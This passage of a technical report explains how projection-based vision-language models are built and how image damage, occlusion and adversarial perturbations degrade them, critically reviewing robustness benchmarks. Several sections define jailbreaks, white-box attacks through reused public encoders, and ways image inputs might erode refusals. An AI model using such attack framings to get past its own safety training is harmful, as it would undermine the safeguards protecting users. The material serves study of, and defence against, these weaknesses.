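# Vision-Language Models Built from a Vision Encoder, a Projector and a Language Model: Inherited and Compound Vulnerabilities

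## What is a projection-based vision-language model, and what can it inherit?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, answer a question about a chart or read the total from a receipt. A projection-based VLM consists of three neural networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. The projector, a much smaller network, converts these into vectors that the language backbone can take as input. The backbone, a large language model, then generates the answer. The encoder and the backbone are usually existing models trained for other purposes, so only the projector has to be new.

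*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the design popular with LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. By 2026 most leading open-source VLMs used it, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026).

Reuse makes these models cheap to build, but it may also carry over safety problems from their parts. Damaged or manipulated images can mislead vision encoders, and some inputs make language models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A model that combines the two might have either or both of these faults, or a new one that neither part had.

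### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its parts are public and simple. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists the encoder as CLIP ViT-L at 336 pixels, the backbone as Vicuna-7B v1.5, and the projector as a two-layer perceptron. CLIP is an OpenAI network that learned to match images with their captions, Vicuna is an open chat model, and a two-layer perceptron is one of the simplest kinds of neural network.

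The encoder receives an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, 576 in total. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). Each layer of the encoder mixes information between patches, so the output vector for a patch of sky also contains some information about the rest of the scene. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

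The projector treats each of the 576 vectors separately, with the same weights every time:

P(z) = W₂ · GELU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is one patch vector. W₁ widens it from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, GELU is a fixed curve that damps negative values, and W₂ mixes the 4,096 numbers into 4,096 new ones. The final width is no accident: *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives 4,096 as the width of Vicuna-7B's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside the model. The whole visual path is then

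H = P(E(x))

with x the image, E the encoder and H the resulting 576 visual tokens. The user's question becomes a second table of vectors, one per word or word fragment. The model joins the two tables end to end, and the backbone processes the combined sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

The projector works out to about 21 million parameters, with 4.2 million in the first layer and 16.8 million in the second. The backbone it feeds has about 7 billion, so the only new component is about 0.3% of the backbone's size.

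The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* describes the projected image as a short sequence of "visual words" (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). This comparison helps up to a point, but a real word's embedding comes from a fixed table with one row per vocabulary entry, whereas a visual token can lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space, including far from the words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) compared image and text tokens in GLM-5.2, a much larger model of the same type with 743 billion parameters. At the input, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02, which means the two directions were almost unrelated. It rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. The backbone can evidently process inputs that are very unlike words, but its text-only training offers little assurance about how it will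 behave on them.

### What training changes and what it leaves alone

Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The model received an image and a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusted the projector to make the original caption more likely. The frozen language model still influenced how the projector changed, because the error signal passed back through the language model's fixed weights to reach it. Liu and colleagues compared this stage to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model.

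In stage two, the encoder stayed frozen while the projector and the language model were trained. The training data were 158,000 samples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images, which a text-only version of GPT-4 had written from captions and object coordinates.

LLaVA-1.5 kept the two-stage scheme but used more data. Reusing pretrained parts still kept training inexpensive. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 558,000 samples and about six hours of training for the first stage, and 665,000 samples and about twenty hours for the second, on eight A100 GPUs. InstructBLIP, which has a more elaborate projector, had used 129 million image-text pairs for its first stage.

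Training doesn't change a frozen encoder, so inputs that misled it before can still mislead it. Stage two updates the language model's weights using data meant to teach visual conversation. Nothing in the published description suggests that anyone chose this data to preserve refusals. Measurements of the effect on refusals appear later in this report.

Newer models are often trained far more extensively. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that, like LLaVA's, updates only the projector, on 67 billion tokens. The team then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more. The encoder started from SigLIP 2, a public Google network, and had further training before it was added to the model. Such an encoder may keep SigLIP 2's weaknesses, but this can't be assumed without testing.

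At the opposite extreme, Lee and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten trained only a 50-million-parameter projector. It connected a frozen 400-million-parameter encoder from Kimi K2.6 to the frozen 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, a text-only model from a different developer. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, the system scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% when the images were removed. The projector therefore worked, but much of the score came from what the language model could guess from the text. A VLM also inherits this tendency to guess.

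Lee and colleagues first trained the projector on answers with an empty reasoning section. Afterwards, GLM-5.2 stopped reasoning before it answered, even though none of its weights had changed. Further training of the projector, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shown as images, brought the reasoning back. The experiment did not test refusals, but it shows that a frozen language model need not keep its trained behaviour when another component is attached to it.

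### Types of projector

The first LLaVA used a single matrix as its projector. In Liu and colleagues' step-by-step comparison, replacing it with two layers raised scores modestly, for example from 46.8% to 47.3% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Both versions keep one visual token per patch, so they require more computation as resolution rises. LLaVA-NeXT, which encodes a large image in several tiles, can produce 2,880 visual tokens for one picture.

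Many current models therefore merge neighbouring patches. InternVL3.5 takes 448-pixel images and packs each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, which reduces 1,024 vectors to 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL also merges 2 × 2 blocks, using a two-layer network. Google's Gemma 3 averages blocks of 4 × 4 patches, which reduces 4,096 vectors to 256, and then applies one linear layer, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Packing keeps every value so that the next layer can learn which to use, while averaging discards the differences within a block before the linear layer receives them.

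Query-based projectors compress in another way. The best known, BLIP-2's Q-Former, has a fixed set of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from all the image features through attention, which computes a weighted mix of its inputs. The backbone receives only the queries' outputs, so the number of visual tokens no longer depends on the number of patches. This compression may lose spatial detail. Theodoridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues in which neither of two Q-Former-style projectors preserved fine-grained spatial information. The analysis of projector design covers whether this kind of bottleneck also changes a model's security.

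Qwen3-VL does not fit the formula H = P(E(x)), because image features enter its backbone at four points. The main projector converts the encoder's final output into the usual visual tokens. Three more projectors convert features from intermediate encoder layers, and the model adds the results to the internal state at the backbone's first three layers. The Qwen Team adapted this design from DeepStack, an earlier model whose later entry points carry a higher-resolution view of the image.

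Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry the answer depends on. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and supplied the edited version at the main entry only, or at the later entries only. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the main entry changed 65% to 74% of the answers about that object, and editing the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack the pattern reversed, with editing the main entry changing 5% of answers and editing the later entries changing 63%. Models connected in the same way can thus depend on different entries, which is a reason for caution about generalising about "the projector" from one model.

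The projector can be a sizable part of a compact model. Among those that Theodoridis and colleagues examined, it ranged from 12.6 million parameters in InternVL3.5-2B to 436 million in Ovis2.5-2B, about a sixth of that model's parameters.

### Which models use the design

For a benchmark of biological images, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, documented the components of 18 open-weight models. Sixteen pair a separate vision encoder with a language model in the projection-based manner, though one of them, Pixtral, has an encoder that its developer trained from scratch. Six models show the range:

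| Model | Vision encoder | Path into the backbone | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two-layer network, 576 tokens | Vicuna-7B v1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SigLIP | Averaging to 256 tokens, then a linear layer | Gemma 3 4B |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternViT-300M | 2 × 2 merging, two-layer network | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Further-trained SigLIP 2 | 2 × 2 merging, four entry points | Qwen3-8B |
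| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | ViT-H/14 | Cross-attention adapter | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | Linear projection of raw pixels | Gemma 4 12B |

The models in the last two rows don't follow this design. Llama-3.2-Vision uses extra attention layers to feed image information into the language model, rather than adding the image to the sequence of word vectors. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It projects raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the space of word embeddings. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts it and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models of this kind to handle text, sound and images at once. Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start, which makes it a natively multimodal model. The other Gemma 4 models have vision encoders with 150 or 550 million parameters, which Google kept frozen during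 pre-training, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Developers also reuse components from other organisations. Eleven of the 18 models in Rayeed and colleagues' table have a language backbone from Alibaba's Qwen series, including Molmo2 and all five InternVL models, which other organisations built. Three models in the table use the same CLIP encoder. *GroundAnything* (2026), a system for locating objects in images, connects the vision encoder of Kimi K3 to a Qwen3-4B language model through a projector of 27 million parameters. If a weakness survives reuse, it could affect many products at once.

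Several commercial developers do not disclose how their models take in images, so outsiders cannot tell which components those models share with open ones. Findings on open models may well apply to them too.

### Terms for damage, attacks and refusals

Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-aligned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

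A common corruption is image damage that isn't designed to attack the model, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Its effect depends heavily on severity. When Lee and colleagues altered the images in MMMU-Pro for GLM-5.3, fitted with a projector in the same way, moderate noise and brightness changes caused no clear overall loss. Severe noise lowered the score by 21 percentage points, and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17. The text had not changed, so the image changes must have caused the loss. That alone does not show that the encoder was at fault, since severe noise can remove detail that no encoder could recover.

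By contrast, an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation by searching for a change δ to the image x that causes an error while staying within a budget ε, usually written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common measure of δ, this budget limits how much any single pixel value can change. The attacker may aim for any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or for a particular output chosen in advance (a targeted attack).

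How the attacker finds δ depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and internal states, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 involve black-box access, 16 white-box access and 13 partial or mixed access. If a company keeps its own weights private but reuses an encoder that is free to download, an attacker has white-box access to that part of an otherwise closed system.

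Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, as decided by a stated judge. Rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable because they depend on the judge and on which requests are included. A program that treats any reply without an apology as a successful jailbreak will count a rambling, useless answer, while a human reader might not. A study that includes requests the model would have answered anyway will report a higher rate than one that excludes them.

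### Three claims that need different evidence

Writing on this subject often fails to separate three claims. Jain and colleagues, for instance, refer to "new and amplified vulnerabilities" together. Each claim needs a different test, and one can be true when the others are false.

A VLM can inherit weaknesses from both its vision encoder and its language model. Jain and colleagues argue that encoders keep adversarial weaknesses from their earlier training, so images made to fool a standard classifier can also fool the encoder inside a VLM. When the encoder is frozen, as in LLaVA, the same image produces the same distorted features, and a projector that processes each patch separately can't detect the distortion by comparing neighbouring patches. One can test the claim by giving the same image to the encoder alone and to the full VLM, then checking whether the errors match. On the language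 side, the VLM has inherited a weakness if a text jailbreak that worked on the original backbone still works after VLM training.

**Joining the parts creates a new weakness.** In this case, each part works on its own but the combination fails. Theodoridis and colleagues found examples in ordinary perception. They rendered pairs of traffic scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small VLMs to find where the difference was recorded. Sometimes the relevant information was missing, which they call a perceptual failure. In other cases it was present but the model still answered wrongly, which they call a cognitive failure. The two can't be told apart from the answers alone. The safety counterpart would be a language model that refuses a request in text but complies when the same request comes with an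 image, even though the language model had no visual weakness for the VLM to inherit.

In the strict sense, a **compound vulnerability** is a weakness in one component that makes failure in another more likely. Testing for one requires comparing the model under four conditions, with neither problem, each alone, and both together. Finding two faults in the same model, or a high attack success rate, is not enough. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests normally, 15% when the image is noisy and 25% under a text attack. If the two effects merely add up, noise and attack together should give about 35%. A result of 60% would suggest that one problem makes the other worse.

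Du and colleagues made this kind of comparison at the entry points of Qwen3-VL-32B, though they were not studying safety. They gave the later entries a false stripe orientation and asked which way the stripes ran. With a clear image at the main entry, the false signal switched 20% of the answers. With a mildly blurred image there, it switched 81%, although the blur alone had caused no errors. The result shows that two conditions can interact in a real model and that the interaction can go unnoticed until someone measures them together. It is not an example of a vision weakness weakening a refusal, because the researchers planted the conflict by hand and both signals came from the same encoder.

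## How do noise, blur and hidden objects mislead these models?

Noise and blur leave the text of a question untouched, so they can change a VLM's answer only by changing its visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 one can follow the change part of the way. Damage to the image changes a patch vector from z to z + Δz, and the projector turns the changed vector into a shifted visual token. For a small Δz, the shift is approximately

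Δh ≈ W₂ · D · W₁ · Δz

where W₁ and W₂ are the projector's two weight matrices, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the GELU curve at each of the 4,096 intermediate values. The shift may grow or shrink on the way through, depending on its direction, but the projector has no clean version to correct it against.

Image damage also makes the encoder's outputs less distinct. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that common corruptions shrank the variance of CLIP encoders' image vectors both within and between object classes. As the classes move closer together, the visual tokens become less useful to the backbone for telling, say, a dog from a fox.

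When an image is degraded, the backbone still has to produce words, and its training makes some word combinations much more likely than others. Suppose this training makes "yellow" nine times as likely as "green" for a banana. A clear photograph of a green banana might provide evidence of 100 to 1 for green, making green about 11 times as likely as yellow overall. If poor light weakens the evidence to 3 to 1, yellow is three times as likely as green. The model then describes a yellow banana as fluently as it would have described the green one. A VLM doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why degraded images tend to produce plausible errors rather than gibberish.

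*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such expectations can be. The study gave 15 models classic optical illusions, along with altered versions in which the familiar answer was wrong. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for instance, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and the altered version makes them actually unequal. A model scored only if it correctly answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered versions. On matched images without the illusion pattern, the same alteration lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%. Some of the changes were evidently hard to see, but the familiar pattern roughly doubled the drop in score.

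These images were clear, so the experiment measures the effect of expectation, not of image damage. The explanation also varied by model. For Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the loss on illusions was only 0.13 times the loss on the matched images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weak visual processing.

Most errors do not look like pure guesses. Erol had GPT-4o sort two models' failures on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Answers that fitted the usual scene but ignored the image made up 20.4% of the failures in the three main categories for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.2% for the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. Both models more often identified the right object but got its colour, number or action wrong. However, GPT-4o saw only the text, so it could not check what the photographs showed.

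### Ways to score the loss

The simplest measure is the absolute loss Δ, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on damaged ones. Dividing Δ by the clean accuracy gives the relative loss.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, add a measure that allows for guessing from the text. They first run each model with the image removed. Clean accuracy minus this no-image accuracy is the visual gain, and the relative corruption error (RCE) is

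RCE = Δ / visual gain × 100%

At 100%, the damaged image is no more useful than no image. Above 100%, the model would do better without it.

Corruption error, an older measure, comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers. It compares a model's errors with those of a chosen reference model:

CE = (sum of the model's error rates over all severities) / (sum of the reference model's error rates over the same severities)

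The average over all types of corruption is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. Two invented models show how far these measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy, no image | 45% | 28% |
| Accuracy, damaged images | 80% | 32% |
| Absolute loss | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative loss | 11% | 20% |
| RCE | 22% | 67% |
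| Error rate, damaged images | 20% | 68% |

Model A loses more points of accuracy than Model B, but B loses a larger share of its accuracy and two thirds of what the image had added. A would score much better on corruption error, although B already made most of its errors on the undamaged images.

The choice of metric changes real rankings in the same way. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B has the second-worst average RCE of nine models (16.5%) but the third-best mCE (89.1%). Qwen3-VL-4B has the best average RCE (−6.8%) but the sixth-best mCE.

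mCE in particular can be mostly a measure of clean accuracy. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning about images, Qwen3-VL-30B has the best mCE at 62.9%, with Gemma 3 12B as the reference. But on clean images Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3% of questions wrong and Gemma 14.7%, a ratio of 63.3%. Practically all of its advantage was there already. For someone choosing a model to deploy, the final error rate may still be what matters. It says little about whether damage affects one model more than another.

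### What VLM-RobustBench found

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 49 types of image change. These include noise, blur, weather, compression, geometric distortion, masking, colour, resolution, and additions such as watermarks. Forty-two types have low, middle and high severity levels, and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. Two of the models are "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before they answer, and the main comparisons use the other nine.

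Each of the nine models answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each benchmark. The tests changed the images but not the questions. Removing the image lowered the models' average score by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of how damaged images affect the models.

Most mild damage did very little. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity settings cost at most one point on MMBench. A few settings did nearly all the harm, as these average losses in points show:

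| Change to the image (MMBench) | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement by interpolation | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

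Mild spatial distortion can hurt accuracy more than severe damage of other kinds. The main evidence is glass blur, which displaces neighbouring pixels as textured glass would. At low severity it lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the strongest darkening. On 869 questions, 8.1 points is about 70 answers, too many to put down to chance.

The comparison depends on what "low" and "high" mean. Saxena and colleagues set the severity scale for each type separately, so low glass blur and high darkening may not match what an ordinary viewer would call low and high. Comparing severities within one type avoids this problem, but glass blur still, oddly, does the most harm at its lowest setting. One possible reason is that only the width of the blur increases with severity, and a wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels.

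Saxena and colleagues go further and call visual severity a weak predictor of difficulty in general. Their figures support this better on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and loss averaged 0.71, and losses above ten points rose from 2 of 378 cases at low severity to 38 at high severity. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was 0.34, and in 56% of cases a milder setting did more harm than a stronger one. However, that count includes reversals of any size, and a single MMMU-Pro question is worth 0.19 points. Fixed random seeds make the results repeatable, but the results still depend partly on which questions happened to be sampled.

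Some of the on-or-off changes were also surprisingly harmful. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it left to right by 6.9. The losses from flips are hard to interpret because the answer key stayed the same, so a model that correctly placed a mirrored object on the left could be marked wrong.

#### Why spatial changes might matter most

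Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how encoders cut images into patches. Stretching or displacing pixels rearranges the inside of each patch, so it no longer resembles the patches in the encoder's training data. Darkening and compression leave the arrangement mostly intact. This explanation fits the ranking, but the study measured only final answers, not encoder features. For enlargement, which caused the largest loss (33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B), the results also don't separate the effect of interpolation from the effect of how each model resizes a very large image.

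Severe shot noise lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma 3 12B and 12.4 for the InternVL3.5 models, but only 5.1 for Qwen3-VL and 5.6 for Molmo2. Model size explained little of this difference, since the 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3-VL had the same rate of severe failures. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both started from the Qwen3-8B language model, yet severe pixelation lowered the first model's score by 12.7 points and the second's by 7.8, which points to the visual components or the later joint training. Saxena and colleagues favour architecture as the explanation, but the families also differ in encoders, resolutions and training data, so the benchmark can't isolate the cause.

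Longer reasoning did not make up for bad input. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% and the ordinary version scored 35.2%. With severe enlargement, their scores fell to about 27% and 26%, which nearly erased the thinking version's lead.

#### When damage seems to help

Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on MMMU-Pro under 74% of the settings than on clean images, which made its average RCE negative. This is weak evidence of robustness because clean images added only 7.1 points to its score, so small changes in its guesses could outweigh any loss of visual information.

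Net accuracy understates how many answers change when images are damaged, because some wrong answers become right. Across the nine models, severe damage to MMMU-Pro images turned 4.5% of answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a net loss of under two points. On MMBench, the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that broad benchmarks obscure differences in robustness partly because they include many questions whose answers barely change when the image is damaged, or barely differ between models. Its benchmark, BENCH-C, focuses on questions where damage does affect the answers. It also records shifts in the probabilities of the answer options, which can reveal a drop in confidence even when the model's answer is still correct. Questions the model originally got right are treated separately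 from those it got wrong.

Sensitivity to corruption also differed between tasks in a 2025 study by Usama and colleagues, which Saxena and colleagues cite. Within MMBench, scores fell most on questions about image style and on attribute comparisons, by an average of 5.3 points each. They fell by 4.8 points on questions about structured images with text. A developer may therefore learn little from a single robustness score about a system that mainly reads labels or one that mainly recognises objects.

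### Hidden objects

Noise and blur weaken the evidence in an image, whereas occlusion removes it. A better encoder might recover a blurred pedestrian, but no encoder can recover one who is completely hidden behind a van. The model can infer what is hidden from what remains visible, or it can answer that it can't tell. Anyone designing an occlusion test has to decide which of these to count as correct.

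The three kinds of mask in VLM-RobustBench did less harm than one might expect. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the strongest mask over the centre of the image lowered its MMBench score by 5.7 points, about the same as mild glass blur (5.6). Many answers may not depend on the hidden part, or the models may guess well from the rest.

Vision-language models can use context to guess what a hidden object is. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the main object in photographs with a silhouette and asked models to name it. InstructBLIP named 60.0% of the objects in the original photographs, 41.7% of the silhouettes when the background remained, and 19.4% when the background was plain white, so the background added about 22 percentage points. Inferring an object from its surroundings is sensible, and people do it constantly, but it will fail when the hidden object is unusual for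 its setting, such as a child on a motorway.

Two 2025 benchmarks test occlusion more directly. In *CAPTURe* (2025), models count objects, some of which are occluded. A count is more informative than a multiple-choice letter because it shows how far off the model was and in which direction. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built O-Bench, a set of 1,365 images with questions about occlusion. They composed the scenes in layers from the SA-1B image collection, so they should know what is behind each covering object.

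### Low light, motion blur and occlusion in street scenes

Multiple-choice tests supply the possible answers, but a driving system would have to notice a cyclist unprompted. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, studied this with photographs from Cityscapes, a standard set of urban street scenes. They degraded the images in three ways, each at three severities: darkening them and adding noise, applying motion blur, or covering 8% to 25% of the image with a rectangle.

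They define three measures. The hallucination rate is the share of the object classes named by the model that are not in the scene, averaged over images:

HR = average of |named classes not in the scene| / |named classes|

The critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical class, such as pedestrians or traffic signs. The safety misinterpretation rate is the share in which its answer to "is it safe to proceed?" differs from the reference answer. Suppose a scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and the model names a car, a pedestrian and a bicycle. The bicycle gives the model a hallucination score of one third for that image, and the image counts toward the critical omission rate because the model left out the traffic light.

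Of the three main models, only Qwen2-VL has a language backbone; CLIP and SigLIP are standalone encoders. Motion blur had the clearest effect on Qwen2-VL. From clean images to the strongest blur, the model's hallucination rate rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and its critical omissions rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Low light had no consistent effect on omissions, which were 0.70 in the darkest images.

Qwen2-VL already left out something critical in 72% of undamaged scenes, which weakens the study's main conclusion that modest damage causes severe failures. An image counts as a failure if the description misses even one critical class. A busy street contains several, so a short description will often fail because of its length.

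The safety measure is less reliable. Qwen2-VL's misinterpretation rate was between 0.98 and 1.0 in every condition, including clean images. But the scoring program could extract a yes or no from only 2% to 22% of the model's replies and counted the rest as failures, so the rate mostly reflects the format of the answers.

When a rectangle covered part of the scene, Qwen2-VL's hallucination score fell from 0.12 to between 0.07 and 0.09, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the scene better. Cheng and Li compare its description with the contents of the original scene, so they don't count a correct guess about a hidden pedestrian as hallucination, and they count failing to mention that pedestrian as an omission.

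They also show an example in which a rectangle covers the middle of a crossing and a proprietary GPT-family model answers that it is uncertain whether to proceed. The model had just described people crossing on the visible side, so "no" would have been the better answer. If the rectangle had hidden everyone, "uncertain" would have been right but would still have counted as wrong under the measure.

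Cheng and Li also argue that image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, is a poor guide to how well a VLM will understand the same damaged scene. The VLMs received only the images, not the segmentation results, so the study compares two systems and doesn't test whether errors in one spread to the other. Some of the segmentation losses were large. In the darkest images, one model's average overlap with the correct labels fell from 0.77 to 0.26.

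### Where along the path the information is lost

The main contrary evidence comes from Chandhok and colleagues, who describe VLMs as "fairly robust to many common corruptions". They take this premise from earlier work and suggest that such effects are common in training data. For their own test they chose seven corruptions that affect the models more: four kinds of noise, two of blur, and snow. Even so, the models' written answers lost at most 6.8 points on recognising objects in Pascal VOC, an older set of everyday photographs.

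This finding can largely be reconciled with VLM-RobustBench. Both studies find that ordinary noise and blur often lower scores by a few points. The losses of around 30 points in VLM-RobustBench came from enlargement and elastic stretching, which Chandhok and colleagues didn't test. They also used older models, and their task of naming one object from a list is easier than most of MMBench.

More useful here is that they measured accuracy at each stage. They trained a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, on the averaged output of the encoder, another on that of the projector, and a third on that of the backbone. They then compared all three with the model's written answers. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images was as follows:

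| Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Backbone probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

Nearly all the damage is already visible at the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, corruption lowered the score by 6.0 points at the encoder and 6.5 after the projector. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the projector stage is the least robust. They also conclude that the Q-Former in the BLIP models is more stable than LLaVA's simpler projector, but the losses added after the encoder don't support this. Those losses were 0.8 points for BLIP-2, zero for InstructBLIP, 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 for LLaVA-NeXT. The BLIP models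 did better mainly because their encoder features had lost less.

Corruption reduced the accuracy of the written answers less than that of the encoder probes in all four models. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the backbone failing to use much of the visual information in the first place, rather than to it repairing the damage. In the most extreme case, BLIP-2's written answers were right only 38% of the time on clean images, and corruption made no difference.

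Results on clean images support this reading. In identifying dog breeds, the encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.9% and the projector probe 88.7%, but the model's written answers scored 19.9%. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. So corruption does its harm at the encoder, while a separate and sometimes much larger loss occurs in the language model even on clean images.

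However, a probe measures only what a simple classifier can extract from an averaged vector, which may be less than the encoder passes on. In the study's test of spatial relations, LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another 63.0% of the time, while the encoder probe scored 50.2%. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, about the level of chance, so LLaVA-1.5's additional correct answers must have relied on information that passed through the encoder but that the probe missed. A fall in probe accuracy under noise might likewise mean that the information is harder to extract rather than lost.

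Spatial changes sometimes do less damage than the loss of texture and colour. When Chandhok and colleagues shuffled patches of the image, which destroys the shape of objects, the score for LLaVA-NeXT's written answers fell by only 2.3 points. It fell by 15.1 points when they reduced the image to outlines, which keeps the shape but discards texture and colour. This may still be compatible with the explanation from Saxena and colleagues, since shuffling leaves the inside of each patch intact while glass blur disturbs it. The results suggest that object recognition depends more on what is in the patches than on their order.

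### Do compressed models cope worse?

Phones, cars and robots often have room only for a compressed model, and they take many blurred pictures. Erol compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with SmolVLM2-500M, a far smaller model at 16 bits per weight. The blur test used 100 images for which both models had answered correctly before blurring. After moderate blur, each model still got 97 right.

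An equal loss of three points is weak evidence that the two models are equally robust. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for each loss ran from zero to seven points. The models also differ in size, precision and architecture, as Erol points out, so the effect of one difference could have cancelled the effect of another. Selecting images that both models had handled correctly probably also favoured easy ones.

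Erol tried to separate these factors by running two more models on the same images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16 bits scored 97% both before and after the blur, and the 3B version fell from 81% to 77%. The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the 7B model got the same number of blurred images right, so the first result does not support Erol's suggestion that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The 4-bit version's score fell three points only because the selection rule had guaranteed it a perfect score before the blur. The comparison with the 3B version gives slightly more reason to think that size helps, but it rests on four images.

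The study's results on confidence are better supported, since they cover 2,000 VQAv2 questions with undamaged images. A device could in principle guard against bad images by rejecting low-confidence answers. For the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of its output words, was 0.999, and every answer scored at least 0.9, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. SmolVLM2-500M was also overconfident, but its scores varied enough to give some warning of wrong answers.

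## How can an almost invisible change to an image control what the model reports?

An attacker can calculate which small change to an image will affect a particular model most, whereas noise and blur are not tailored to any model. The calculated change can make the model describe a different picture altogether.

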